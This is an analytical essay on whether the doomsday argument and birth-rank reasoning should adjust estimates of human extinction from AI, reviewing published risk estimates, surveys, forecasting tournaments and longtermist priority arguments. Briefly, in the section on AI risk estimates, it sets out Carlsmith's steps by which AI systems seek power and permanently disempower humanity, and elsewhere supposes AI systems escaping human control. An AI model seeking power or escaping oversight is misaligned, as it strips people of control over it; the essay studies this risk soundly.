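Many people have no estimate of their own and adopt the median of a group. Some tournament forecasters have used the doomsday argument, so a group's median may already reflect it. In an invented panel of five, the members would give 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% based on the evidence about AI alone, with a median of 3%. The members at 2% and 3% then apply Leslie's factor of 12.7 and report 21% and 28%, which raises the published median to 8%. A reader who applies the factor again gets 52%, although applying it once to the original median would have given 28%.

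Dividing a median's odds by 12.7 cannot correct it, because the distortion depends on which members made the adjustment. If the members at 5% and 8% had used the argument instead, they would have reported 40% and 52%, and the median would have stayed at 3%, though a mean would have risen in both cases. Readers can learn who made the adjustment only from the panel's written explanations.

Lists of published estimates can also lead readers to count the same evidence twice. Leslie's figure of 30% appears beside estimates that don't use birth rank. If he started from 5%, based on his survey of dangers, and raised it to 30% because of birth rank, a reader who took 30% as a prior and repeated his adjustment would count birth rank twice and reach about 78%.

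### Survival records and the anthropic shadow

Researchers sometimes adjust extinction estimates for our position as observers without mentioning birth rank. Geologists can count craters and eruptions, but nobody could find traces of a catastrophe that had permanently ended life on Earth. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. They argued that the historical record leads us to underestimate how often potentially fatal catastrophes occur. If so, a forecaster should raise any estimate based on that record before she considers birth rank.

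Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the record needs no such correction. In his model, a supervolcano may erupt before each generation of Earthlings, with an unknown probability P. Life survives each eruption with a known probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large, and finds that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. None of these eruptions wiped out life, or Jack would not be there. Thomas claims that Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as he would be if he were estimating a coin's bias from n tosses.

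Thomas imagines a man called Jacob, who tosses a coin of unknown bias, and a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the bias, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Thomas then replaces heads with eruptions and barks with fatal eruptions. He thinks that Jill, a Martian who is in no danger, should reason about the Earth as Jacob does about the coin. Once she has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about the eruption rate. Unlike Jill, Jack could not have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. But they know the same history, so Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should favour one eruption rate over another if being Jill does not.

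The case for the anthropic shadow relies on a calculation that Thomas accepts. If the chance of an eruption in each generation is 50% and life survives only 10% of eruptions, survivors will probably find that eruptions occurred in only about one generation in 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they should expect to find. But Thomas argues that Jack should not multiply the rate he finds by 5.5, because the long survival of life is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare.

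An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Jack's people have lived through 11 generations with one eruption, and he is comparing an eruption rate of 1/2 per generation with a rate of 1/11. Surviving all 11 generations is about 281 times as probable on the lower rate. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable on the higher rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 tosses favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same amount, so the danger to Jack's ancestors doesn't change the result. Someone who used only the 3.9 would be ignoring the base rate, like a doctor who interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

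Thomas attributes the appeal of the anthropic shadow to misleading analogies. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so she learns almost nothing about small ones from her catch. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond contains no small fish, even though she could not have caught any. Jack's survival is like the size of the holes in the second case, because it is itself evidence.

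Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 study of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species' survival for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. The three researchers worried that observers might need a long time to develop and would therefore find a long safe past whatever the risk was. Thomas replies that a long safe past is still evidence of low risk, even if we could not have observed anything else. When he includes all the evidence in their model, he gets the original figures again.

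AI has no geological record, but a forecaster might count incidents in which AI systems escaped human control without lasting harm, then scale up their rate to correct for the anthropic shadow. If she also applied the doomsday argument, she would have adjusted twice for the fact that she is alive to make the forecast, and Thomas's analysis gives her no reason to make the first adjustment. His model, however, assumes that Jack knows how deadly an eruption is. Nobody knows how likely an AI incident is to kill everyone, so even an accurate count of incidents would not yield a probability of extinction.

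Thomas's comparison of Jacob with Jill depends on his rejecting the doomsday argument, because eruptions affect how many people ever live and coin tosses do not. But a commenter named Trammell showed that even accepting SSA does not bring the anthropic shadow back, in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Rose (2024) had shared *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*.

In one of Trammell's examples, the world lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. The risk of a catastrophe after the first period is either 50% or zero, with equal prior probability. Under SSA, the first observer should be 60% confident that the world is the dangerous one, because dangerous worlds have fewer observers on average. Under SIA, she should be 50% confident. The second observer should be one-third confident under either assumption. Someone who started at 50% and learned that any other event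 with the same chances, such as rain, had not happened would also end up at one-third.

The example also shows why an old forecast can be a bad starting point. If the second observer starts from the first observer's 60% and updates only on survival, she ends at 43% instead of 33%. The extra ten percentage points come from a doomsday adjustment that was right, under SSA, for the first observer's position but not for hers. She should start from the original 50% and take her own position into account once.

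Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that SSA and SIA no longer agree for the second observer if there are two planets. If the possible risks are 50% and 10%, SSA gives the higher one a probability of about 38.5%, and SIA about 35.7%. Trammell answered that this gap is a remnant of the doomsday shift, because the observer still does not know how many people the other planet will have. If that is correct, the only shadow that standard SSA leaves is part of the doomsday argument, and a forecaster who adjusted for both would count that part twice. Finnveden thought that a larger shadow might follow from an unusual reference class, such as people at a given stage in the history of young civilisations, but he found that a wild choice.

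Birth rank also overlaps with the survival record in a simpler way. If you are roughly the 118 billionth human, humanity has lasted long enough for 118 billion births. A forecaster who has already used this long survival to justify a low estimate of natural risks has counted that part of the evidence, and only the factor of 1/N remains. Double counting is also a risk with arguments from our unusual moment. Mogensen examines a descendant of the doomsday argument that starts from how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever live. Anyone who combines it with birth rank has to ask how likely we are to be so important given that we live this early, because the earliest people in a long history may have unusual influence over the rest of it.

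### How to count birth rank once

To avoid these mistakes, a forecaster should list what her estimate depends on before she thinks about birth rank. The list should include the evidence about AI, any survival records, any estimates from other people, and whether she assumed that she lives now. She can then remove every adjustment for our position in history.

Suppose she began with the panel's published median of 8%. The members' explanations show that two of them raised their figures, so she restores their original 2% and 3%, and the median falls to 3%. If she has only a final figure and the Bayes factor, she can divide the final odds by the factor, which turns Leslie's 40% back into 5%. If she has only a final figure and knows that birth rank played some part in it, she cannot recover the original and needs a different starting point. She should also undo any increase made for the anthropic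 shadow.

The next step is to apply birth rank once, to all the futures together. Suppose she gives a 3% probability to extinction from AI around 2050, 47% to ten thousand more years on Earth and 50% to expansion into space. The total number of births in each future is the same as in the earlier example. The update raises the probability of extinction from 3% to 37%. If she had kept the 8% and taken the extra five points from the ten thousand years on Earth, the update would have raised it to 64%.

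She should report both the 3% and the 37%, and explain that she gets the 37% by assuming SSA with all humans as the reference class, rejecting SIA, and treating the 3% as an estimate that leaves out her place in history. If she already assumed that she lives in 2026 when she estimated the 3%, adding her birth rank leaves it at 3%. She should also publish the population totals and the probabilities of the other futures, so that a reader who expects a smaller population after 2050 can redo the calculation from the 3% instead of adjusting the 37% a second time.

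## How existential-risk researchers weigh the argument

Most researchers who estimate existential risk leave birth rank out of their figures. A few estimates of the total risk to humanity rely on the doomsday argument, but estimates of the risk from AI usually come from surveys, personal judgment or step-by-step calculations. Bostrom has considered the argument and rejected it, but other researchers who leave birth rank out may not have done so.

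### Three well-known estimates of total risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes two ways to estimate humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and subtract the sum from one. The indirect way relies on general facts about our situation, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life, and needs fewer guesses about future technology. Bostrom considers the doomsday argument as an indirect method. He says it may be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for using it do not hold, so "applying it to our actual case would be a mistake". In the annotated list *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, he says another of his papers outlines what he thinks is the argument's "real flaw".

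Bostrom thinks that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. The estimate covers no set period and includes disasters that people would survive. He also says that the indirect arguments "add important constraints" to the direct evidence, which might suggest that birth rank contributed to the 25%.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) encourage that reading in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, where they write that Bostrom's figure appears to start from a prior belief derived from analytical arguments. They put the doomsday argument in that category, but Bostrom had already ruled it out. The category also includes his own simulation argument, which he accepts and calls pessimistic. According to that argument, anyone who doubts that we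 live in a computer simulation should believe either that humanity will almost certainly never reach a far more advanced stage or that almost no advanced civilisation runs many simulations of its ancestors. General reasoning about observers may therefore have raised Bostrom's figure, but nothing suggests that the doomsday argument's reasoning from birth rank did.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI that does not share human goals at about one in ten. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates includes both figures, along with Ord's estimate of about a 50% chance that humanity will avoid every existential catastrophe and achieve something close to the best future open to it. The 50% estimate is hard to reconcile with a full birth-rank update, which cut the probability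 of expansion into space from 50% to 0.006% in the earlier example with three possible futures. Ord could accept the update and still say 50% only if he thought the best future might contain few births, perhaps because people would live for a very long time.

Ord's estimates for separate hazards also show no sign of a doomsday-argument update, which would have multiplied them all by about the same factor. He puts the risk from an asteroid or comet at one in a million, slightly below the 1.3 in a million that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave in a 2015 report based on expert opinion. His estimate for a supervolcano is one in 10,000, more than 300 times theirs. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets of estimates could differ for many other reasons.

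The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation on Earth will survive to the end of the century. This is not an estimate of extinction, because billions of people could still be born after civilisation collapsed. Beard and colleagues class it as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning. It is impossible to tell from the figure alone whether birth rank influenced it.

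### Published totals that use birth rank

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared the methods behind them. In an earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) explain that the search began with three existing catalogues and continued through citations and conversations with colleagues.

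Beard and colleagues rate each method from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence available. Handling of uncertainty includes whether the method lets researchers say how unsure they are. Accessibility is whether small research groups can apply it, and utility is whether the results are credible and help people choose policies. The doomsday argument gets High for accessibility and Very Low for the other three. The simulation argument gets the same ratings, as does the Great Filter, the idea that some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible from space must be extremely improbable. Surveys of experts do somewhat better, with Medium for rigour and accessibility and Low for uncertainty and utility.

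The ratings are low partly because different versions of the doomsday argument give very different figures. Beard and colleagues cite Gott's estimate of a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, and Simpson's estimate of a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. They say researchers could show some of this uncertainty by repeating the calculation with different assumptions, but seldom do.

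The rating for rigour fits forecasts based only on age or birth rank better than it fits the Carter-Leslie version, which keeps all the evidence behind a forecaster's own estimate. The rating for utility fits both, because raising an estimate from 5% to 51% would not help a government choose safety measures that work. A diagram of the ways an AI system could fail might help with that choice.

Beard and colleagues still see a use for the doomsday argument as a source of priors. Scientists can usually correct a poor prior with more data, but there is little evidence about human extinction, so the prior matters more. Suppose someone begins with Simpson's 13% for extinction by the end of the century, and evidence about particular dangers favours survival by 5 to 1. Her estimate falls to about 3%. If she had begun with 1%, the same evidence would have lowered it to 0.2%.

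The review attributes this approach to Willard Wells, who wrote *Apocalypse When?* (2009), and to Leslie, although Leslie started from the dangers. Someone who starts from birth rank has to know how strongly the evidence about AI favours extinction over survival. Surveys of AI experts report only final probabilities, so using a survey's 3% to adjust Simpson's 13% would require knowing what the experts believed before they looked at the evidence.

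Four of the 12 estimates of total risk in Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, use some version of the doomsday argument. They come from Leslie, Gott, Wells and Simpson. Aird converts eight of the 12 into a risk per century, and the table gives these with the basis of each figure. William MacAskill, a philosopher, gave his estimate in a podcast interview. The conference was a 2008 meeting in Oxford on global catastrophic risks.

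| Source | Published estimate | Risk per century | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | 50% that civilisation does not survive the century | 51% | Personal judgment |
| Wells | 0.3–0.4% a year | 30% | Doomsday argument |
| 2008 conference | 19% by 2100 | 20% | Survey of participants |
| Simpson | 0.2% a year | 18% | Doomsday argument |
| Ord | 17% by 2120 | 17% | Personal judgment |
| Leslie | At least 30% in five centuries | 7% | Dangers, adjusted for birth rank |
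| MacAskill | 1% this century | 1.3% | Personal judgment |
| Metaculus (2019) | 1% by 2100 | 1.3% | Median of forecasters |

The mean of the eight converted figures is 18.2%, with or without the three that use the doomsday argument. Removing those three lowers the median only from 17.6% to 17.0%. The small difference is a coincidence, since the three figures range from 7% to 30%, but it means that including them would not have misled someone by much if they adopted the average as a starting estimate. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's figures.

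Such lists can also mix estimates of different outcomes. Aird points out that Simpson's 0.2% a year refers to "global catastrophic risk", while Beard and colleagues seem to treat it as a risk of extinction. Simpson's figure compounds to 18% over a hundred years, which they report as 20%. The figures for Rees and Ord also cover more than extinction, so the average of the listed estimates is not a suitable prior for a birth-rank update.

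### Estimates of the risk from AI

The nine AI estimates in Aird's database range from 0.05% to 50%, and none of the entries mentions birth rank. Some are very informal. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he "made up" his figure of 10%, and Stuart Armstrong said in an interview that his estimate "fluctuates a lot". The lowest figure comes from James Fodor's reply to Ord and covers only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe.

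Rowe and Beard describe the methods behind four AI figures, all of which come from surveys or expert opinion. At the 2008 conference in Oxford, participants' median best guess for the probability of human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 was 5%. Vincent Müller and Bostrom later asked 550 people to suppose that human-level machine intelligence would exist one day. The 170 who replied divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and gave the worst an average of 18%. A 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers used a similar scale, and the median for the worst outcome was 5%. Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0 to 10% came from a literature review and expert workshops.

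Beard and colleagues found that every AI source in their review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, so the doomsday argument could have influenced the estimates. People attending a conference on global catastrophic risks were more likely than most to have heard of the argument, and some may have allowed for it in their answers, but their 5% median estimate doesn't show whether they did.

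Estimates that break the risk into steps are easier to check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones:

- By 2070, people will be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
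- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%).
- They will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
- This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps to get a risk of about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. None of the steps depends on how many people have been born or ever will be. Someone could only apply a birth-rank update after the multiplication, when comparing this catastrophe with other futures, and would also have to divide the 5% between extinction and disempowerment that people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel instead divided the risk by how fast AI progresses, which also has nothing to do with birth rank.

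The clearest evidence of forecasters using the doomsday argument comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI.

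Forecasters in the tournament also estimated how many more people will ever be born. Most combined an estimate of how long humanity will last with an estimate of future birth rates, according to the organisers, but others used the doomsday argument. The median answers were three to four times lower than the total would be if about 130 million people were born each year until the median predicted date of extinction. Doomsday-style reasoning could have lowered them, but so could expecting birth rates to fall. Medians from separate questions may also be inconsistent with each other, as Beard and colleagues note about surveys in general.

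The organisers' remark about the doomsday argument concerns the question about births, so it is not evidence that the argument raised the 3% estimate for AI. A forecaster could have used the argument to answer the question about births and only evidence about AI to answer the question about AI. Her answers might then conflict. If the argument convinced her that few people remain to be born, she should also have considered extinction more likely, unless she expected the population to dwindle or people to live much longer.

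The tournament's results so far don't show whether participants were right to use the doomsday argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer a high estimate of extinction risk to a low one.

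### Why researchers leave birth rank out

Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument, but researchers who never mention it may have reasons other than rejecting it. Many of the machine-learning researchers who answer surveys have probably never come across it, and a question about the effects of AI would not prompt them to think about birth rank. Their silence is therefore not evidence against the argument.

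Others may leave out the doomsday update because it makes little difference to how their estimates are used. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses of a probability: predicting an event, setting priorities among risks, and helping people to coordinate. Setting priorities may only require knowing which risk is larger, and the update does not change the order of two dangers that would end humanity at about the same date. Prediction depends on the size of the probability, so someone who accepts the update should include it when making a prediction.

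A researcher might also publish an estimate based only on evidence about AI and let readers decide whether to adjust it for the doomsday argument. This division of labour is sensible because expertise in AI does not help anyone choose a reference class. But it works only if somebody eventually makes the adjustment or explains why it is unnecessary, and most published estimates of AI risk leave that to the reader.

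### Giving the argument partial weight

A forecaster who is unsure whether the update is valid does not have to choose between ignoring it and accepting it in full. Let q be her confidence that it applies to her estimate, p her estimate without it, and p′ her estimate with it. If q does not depend on which future occurs, her overall probability is

q × p′ + (1 − q) × p.

In the example with three possible futures, the doomsday argument raised the researcher's estimate from 5% to 51%. If she gives the argument a 10% chance of being valid, her overall estimate is 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 10%.

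The update applies in full only if the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is correct, the reference class consists of humans, the self-indication assumption (SIA) and similar rules are wrong, and her 5% estimate doesn't already account for her place in history. If she gives these conditions probabilities of 60%, 60%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 9%. A value of q near 10% is therefore reasonable for someone who considers each condition about as likely as not.

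Alexey Turchin argues for this kind of averaging in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*. He says that most attempted refutations of the doomsday argument have weak points, so we should be uncertain about both the argument and the refutations. He estimates the probability that the argument is valid by treating the opinions of scientists who have written about it as trades in a prediction market. He gets about 0.4 for some form of the argument, and less for a strong form that predicts the end in the near future. Using 0.4 in the example would give 23%, but that is too high even on Turchin's view, because some forms of the argument give much less than 51%.

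Turchin's basic point is hard to dispute. Someone who leaves their estimate at 5% is assuming with certainty that the update doesn't apply, and philosophers have disagreed about it for so long that such certainty is hard to justify. Giving the update partial weight also limits how much the result depends on guesses about future populations. The table compares the earlier example with the case in which expansion into space is the only alternative to extinction.

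| Confidence in the update (q) | Three possible futures | Extinction or expansion only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 40% | 23% | 43% |
| 100% | 51% | 99.98% |

The choice of alternatives changes the estimate by almost 49 percentage points if a forecaster has full confidence in the update, but by only about five points at 10% confidence. A forecaster who starts at 5% and has 10% confidence in the update can't go above 14.5%, however large the assumed population.

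One objection is that nobody knows how to set q. Turchin's method relies on published opinions, and philosophers who write about the doomsday argument may have unusually strong views on it. A real prediction market could not help, because no future event will show whether SSA is true. Beard and colleagues favour structured methods in which experts explain their estimates and revise them after reading other people's reasons. Philosophers could try this, but they have been reading one another's reasons for decades without agreeing.

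The argument is also not simply valid or invalid. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% weight to the version that counts only humans and 10% to one that counts machine successors, and assumes that an AI takeover would always leave 10¹⁶ of them. The second version lowers her estimate from 5% to about 0.001%. If she gives the remaining 80% to her unadjusted estimate, the weighted average is about 9%. The alarming version adds 4.6 percentage points, while the reassuring one removes only half a point, because an estimate of 5% can fall by at most 5 points. Someone who gives a little weight to many speculative arguments will therefore tend to end up with a higher estimate, even if as many of them are reassuring as alarming. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a reason to be strict about which arguments get any weight.

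Some people combine forecasts by averaging the logarithms of the odds, which here would give 6.6% instead of 10%. That method can be useful for pooling the opinions of several forecasters. But here one person is unsure which of two calculations is right, so the ordinary rules of probability require averaging the probabilities themselves.

A more difficult objection is that birth rank might also be evidence about q, the forecaster's confidence in the update. Before the update, she gave 50% to a future with 10¹⁶ people and 45% to one with 1.118 trillion. If SSA is correct, her chance of being among the first 121 billion people was then only about 10%. If she can instead take her place in history for granted, being this early was certain. Her early rank would therefore favour the second view by about 10 to 1 on an ordinary Bayesian comparison. This would lower q from 10% to about 1% and make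 her overall estimate 5.5%.

A defender of SSA can reply that observations cannot count for or against it because it is a rule for reasoning rather than a hypothesis about the world. The defender can then keep the 10% estimate, but has to accept Neal's complaint that no evidence could correct such a rule. The forecaster would be raising her estimate of a physical danger from 5% to 10% because of a confidence in SSA that nothing she observes could change.

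## What the argument would do to the priority of AI risk

A higher estimate of extinction risk from AI justifies spending more money on prevention only if as much depends on humanity's survival as before. But the birth-rank update that raises the estimate also lowers the number of people a forecaster should expect to live if humanity survives. For someone who cares mainly about the far future, that decrease can matter more than the increase in risk.

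### How the stakes shrink as the risk grows

Longtermists think our actions matter most for their effects on the very long-run future. To argue for preventing extinction, they multiply a small change in its probability by an enormous number of lives. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) examines a version of this argument that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then add 100 million lives on average.

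The 1/N in the birth-rank update undoes this multiplication, because the number of lives at stake in a future H grows with N, its total number of births. If P is the probability before the update and P′ the probability after it, then

P′(H) × N = c × P(H) × 1/N × N = c × P(H),

where c is the same for every future. How much a future adds to the expected number of people therefore depends only on its prior probability and not on its size.

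In the earlier example, the forecaster gave 5% to extinction from AI, 45% to ten thousand more years on Earth and 50% to expansion into space. Before the update, she should expect about 5.3 × 10¹⁵ births after 2050 if humanity survives, nearly all of them in space. The update lowers that figure to about 2.2 × 10¹². The updated figure would hardly change if the future in space contained 10³⁰ people instead of 10¹⁶, because the update would make that larger future less probable by the same factor.

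The table shows what this does to an imaginary safety programme that prevents one in every hundred extinctions that AI would otherwise cause.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction from AI | 5% | 51% |
| Expected births after 2050 if humanity survives | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Expected future births that the programme adds | 2.6 trillion | 11 billion |
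| Expected lives it saves among 8 billion people now alive | 4 million | 41 million |

After the doomsday update, the programme does about 230 times less for future people and ten times more for people now alive. If it instead removes a hundredth of the original 5% risk, both of these gains roughly halve, because the update also raises the probability of futures in which the programme fails, as in Leslie's case. The programme still does more for people now alive, and less for future people, than it would without the update.

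Someone who accepts the update and cares only about people now alive should therefore give AI risk more priority. A longtermist who accepts it should give AI risk less priority, although future people would still make up most of what she wants to protect. On these figures, the update reduces the expected number of future births per person now alive from about 650,000 to about 280.

A longtermist who rejects the doomsday argument because she accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) keeps both the 5% and the 5.3 × 10¹⁵, so she thinks extinction less likely than one who accepts the argument, but has a stronger reason to prevent it. If someone unsure about the update gives it 10% confidence, the programme's benefit to future people falls by only about a tenth, but its benefit to people now alive nearly doubles, from 4 million lives to almost 8 million.

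Few people might be born in the future even without extinction from AI. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, or fewer than four for each person alive today. If such a decline were the only alternative to extinction from AI, the birth-rank update would hardly matter.

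The cancellation also depends on counting births. A longtermist who counts years of good life instead can still find a great deal at stake in futures with few births, which the update favours. In one such future, eight billion people stop ageing and live for a million years each. If AI killed everyone before then, 8 × 10¹⁵ years of life would be lost.

### Mogensen's argument from importance

Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* starts from our influence over the future instead of our birth rank. It assumes that we live in what Carl Sagan called the time of perils, when humanity can destroy itself but, if it survives the next few centuries, may spread to other planets and become very hard to wipe out. People alive now would then have unusual power over how many people ever live.

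Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that she could make to the total value of human history through a single action. Someone who could reduce the risk of extinction is therefore important even if she never tries to.

He supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that nobody else is as important as they are. If humanity dies out after 100 billion births, one person in ten is this important. If it survives and reaches 100 trillion, only one in 10,000 is. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we are then a thousand times as likely to be this important if humanity dies out early, which raises a 5% probability of early extinction to about 98%. Harris notes in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, that the result is the same whether the most important group numbers 10 billion or 100 million. It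 depends only on the ratio between the two shares, which is the same ratio that birth rank gives.

Mogensen rejects the original doomsday argument. SIA cancels one factor of 1/N, and he thinks that a person who knows only "I am here now" has already applied that factor. Under SSA, her chance of occupying this particular place and time is 1/N. Someone occupies it even if humanity dies out early, so she must have been born before anyone who would exist only if humanity lasted longer. She then learns nothing more about extinction from her exact birth rank. He compares this to knowing that a witness, Madhav, reported that a mugger wore a blue jumper. Someone who knows this learns nothing more about the mugger from being told that Madhav reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant.

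Importance does not follow from "I am here now", so Mogensen treats it as further evidence for early extinction. SIA cannot cancel this evidence because it has already cancelled the evidence from location. If he is right, accepting SIA no longer prevents the argument from raising a 5% estimate.

However, his own numbers count against this step. Once a woman knows that she was born before anyone who lives only in the longer history, she knows that she is among the first 100 billion people. The 10 billion most important people all belong to that group whether or not humanity dies out early. Her chance of being one of them is 10% in either case, so learning that she is important favours neither hypothesis. Her location and importance together give a factor of 1,000, not a million, and SIA cancels it. Mogensen shows that her importance is new information, but it favours one hypothesis only if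 it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the other, given what she already knew.

Someone who accepts Mogensen's argument need not conclude that extinction is near. He considers several other ways they could revise their beliefs. They could expect the danger to last, so that most people who ever live face about as much risk as we do. But if the risk stays at 15% a century, humanity is more likely than not to die out within 450 years. They could also expect the risk to fall and then rise again when the stars burn out, in perhaps 10¹⁴ years. Our level of danger could then be ordinary, but we would still be unusually important, because far fewer future lives would depend on people at that late stage.

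The remaining possibility is that we have almost no influence over the odds of extinction. Efforts to change them may fail because the world's networks are complex and its institutions are slow. Mogensen leans towards this answer but says he does not know whether it would remove extinction risk from the top of our priorities.

For a longtermist, both answers weaken the case for work on AI safety. If extinction is likely anyway, she should expect a smaller future to protect, and if we have little influence, the work achieves little. For people now alive, a higher risk strengthens the case, while powerlessness still weakens it. Evidence about AI can help to choose between the two answers. For instance, if safety research visibly changed how companies build their systems, it would be harder to believe that nobody can affect the outcome.

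### Whether we live at the most influential time

William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, uses similar reasoning to ask whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. He measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone could do by spending a given amount directly at that time. He doubts that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live.

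MacAskill uses SSA to set the prior probability of being among the million most influential people. If 100 trillion people are still to come, that probability is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would require evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger.

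MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the most influential time in history suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but a pack dealt in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if we conclude that we live at the most influential time, MacAskill thinks it more likely that we have reasoned badly than that we are right. We notice events around us more easily than distant ones, and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to believe that the risk is high.

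MacAskill finds it improbable that we have both great influence and a vast future, but unlike Mogensen, he does not conclude that extinction is near. We can reject the combination by expecting a short future, doubting our influence, or supposing that people in later centuries will have more influence than we do. MacAskill prefers the last option. He accepts SIA, which he says neutralises the doomsday argument but leaves open whether we are unusually influential.

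The weak point in his argument is that it treats us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, although we know that we are early. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live and that the million most influential are all among the first 121 billion. A random person would have a one in 10 billion chance of being among that million, but someone who knows she is among the first 121 billion would have a chance of about one in 121,000. Raising her chance to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 13,000, compared with about a billion for the random person. That still requires strong evidence, but being early makes great influence much less surprising.

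In his original forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill agrees that early generations can shape the values of later ones, and that such general considerations should substantially raise the probability that this century is the most influential. His final estimate is between 0.1% and 1%, though he calls the range "very made-up and very unstable".

He does not think being early is enough, because influence also requires knowledge. An educated European in 1600 could not have known about most threats to humanity's survival and would have done better to pass his money on to us. If our understanding continues to improve, our successors may use our money better than we can. At a real return of 5% a year, the money would also grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

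This is a poor reason to postpone work on a danger that might kill everyone before those 200 years have passed, because the savings and knowledge gained by waiting would come too late to prevent it. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on whether AI presents a decisive danger soon, which is the claim he wants stronger evidence for. Even in the forum post, he thinks a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time might justify spending significant resources on the work that would matter most in that case.

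### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

People often assume that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad shows that the opposite can be true when the danger recurs. In his simplest model, which builds on work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, each century of human existence has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

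v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose that every century has the same extinction risk r and the same value v, and that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries. The action prevents extinction with probability f × r, and surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself, so the action is worth f × v whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high, because the expected future it protects is shorter.

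Even if future centuries are more valuable than this one, the case for prioritizing risk reduction remains weak for someone who thinks the risk is very high. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 times the value of the present century when the risk is 2% a century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%.

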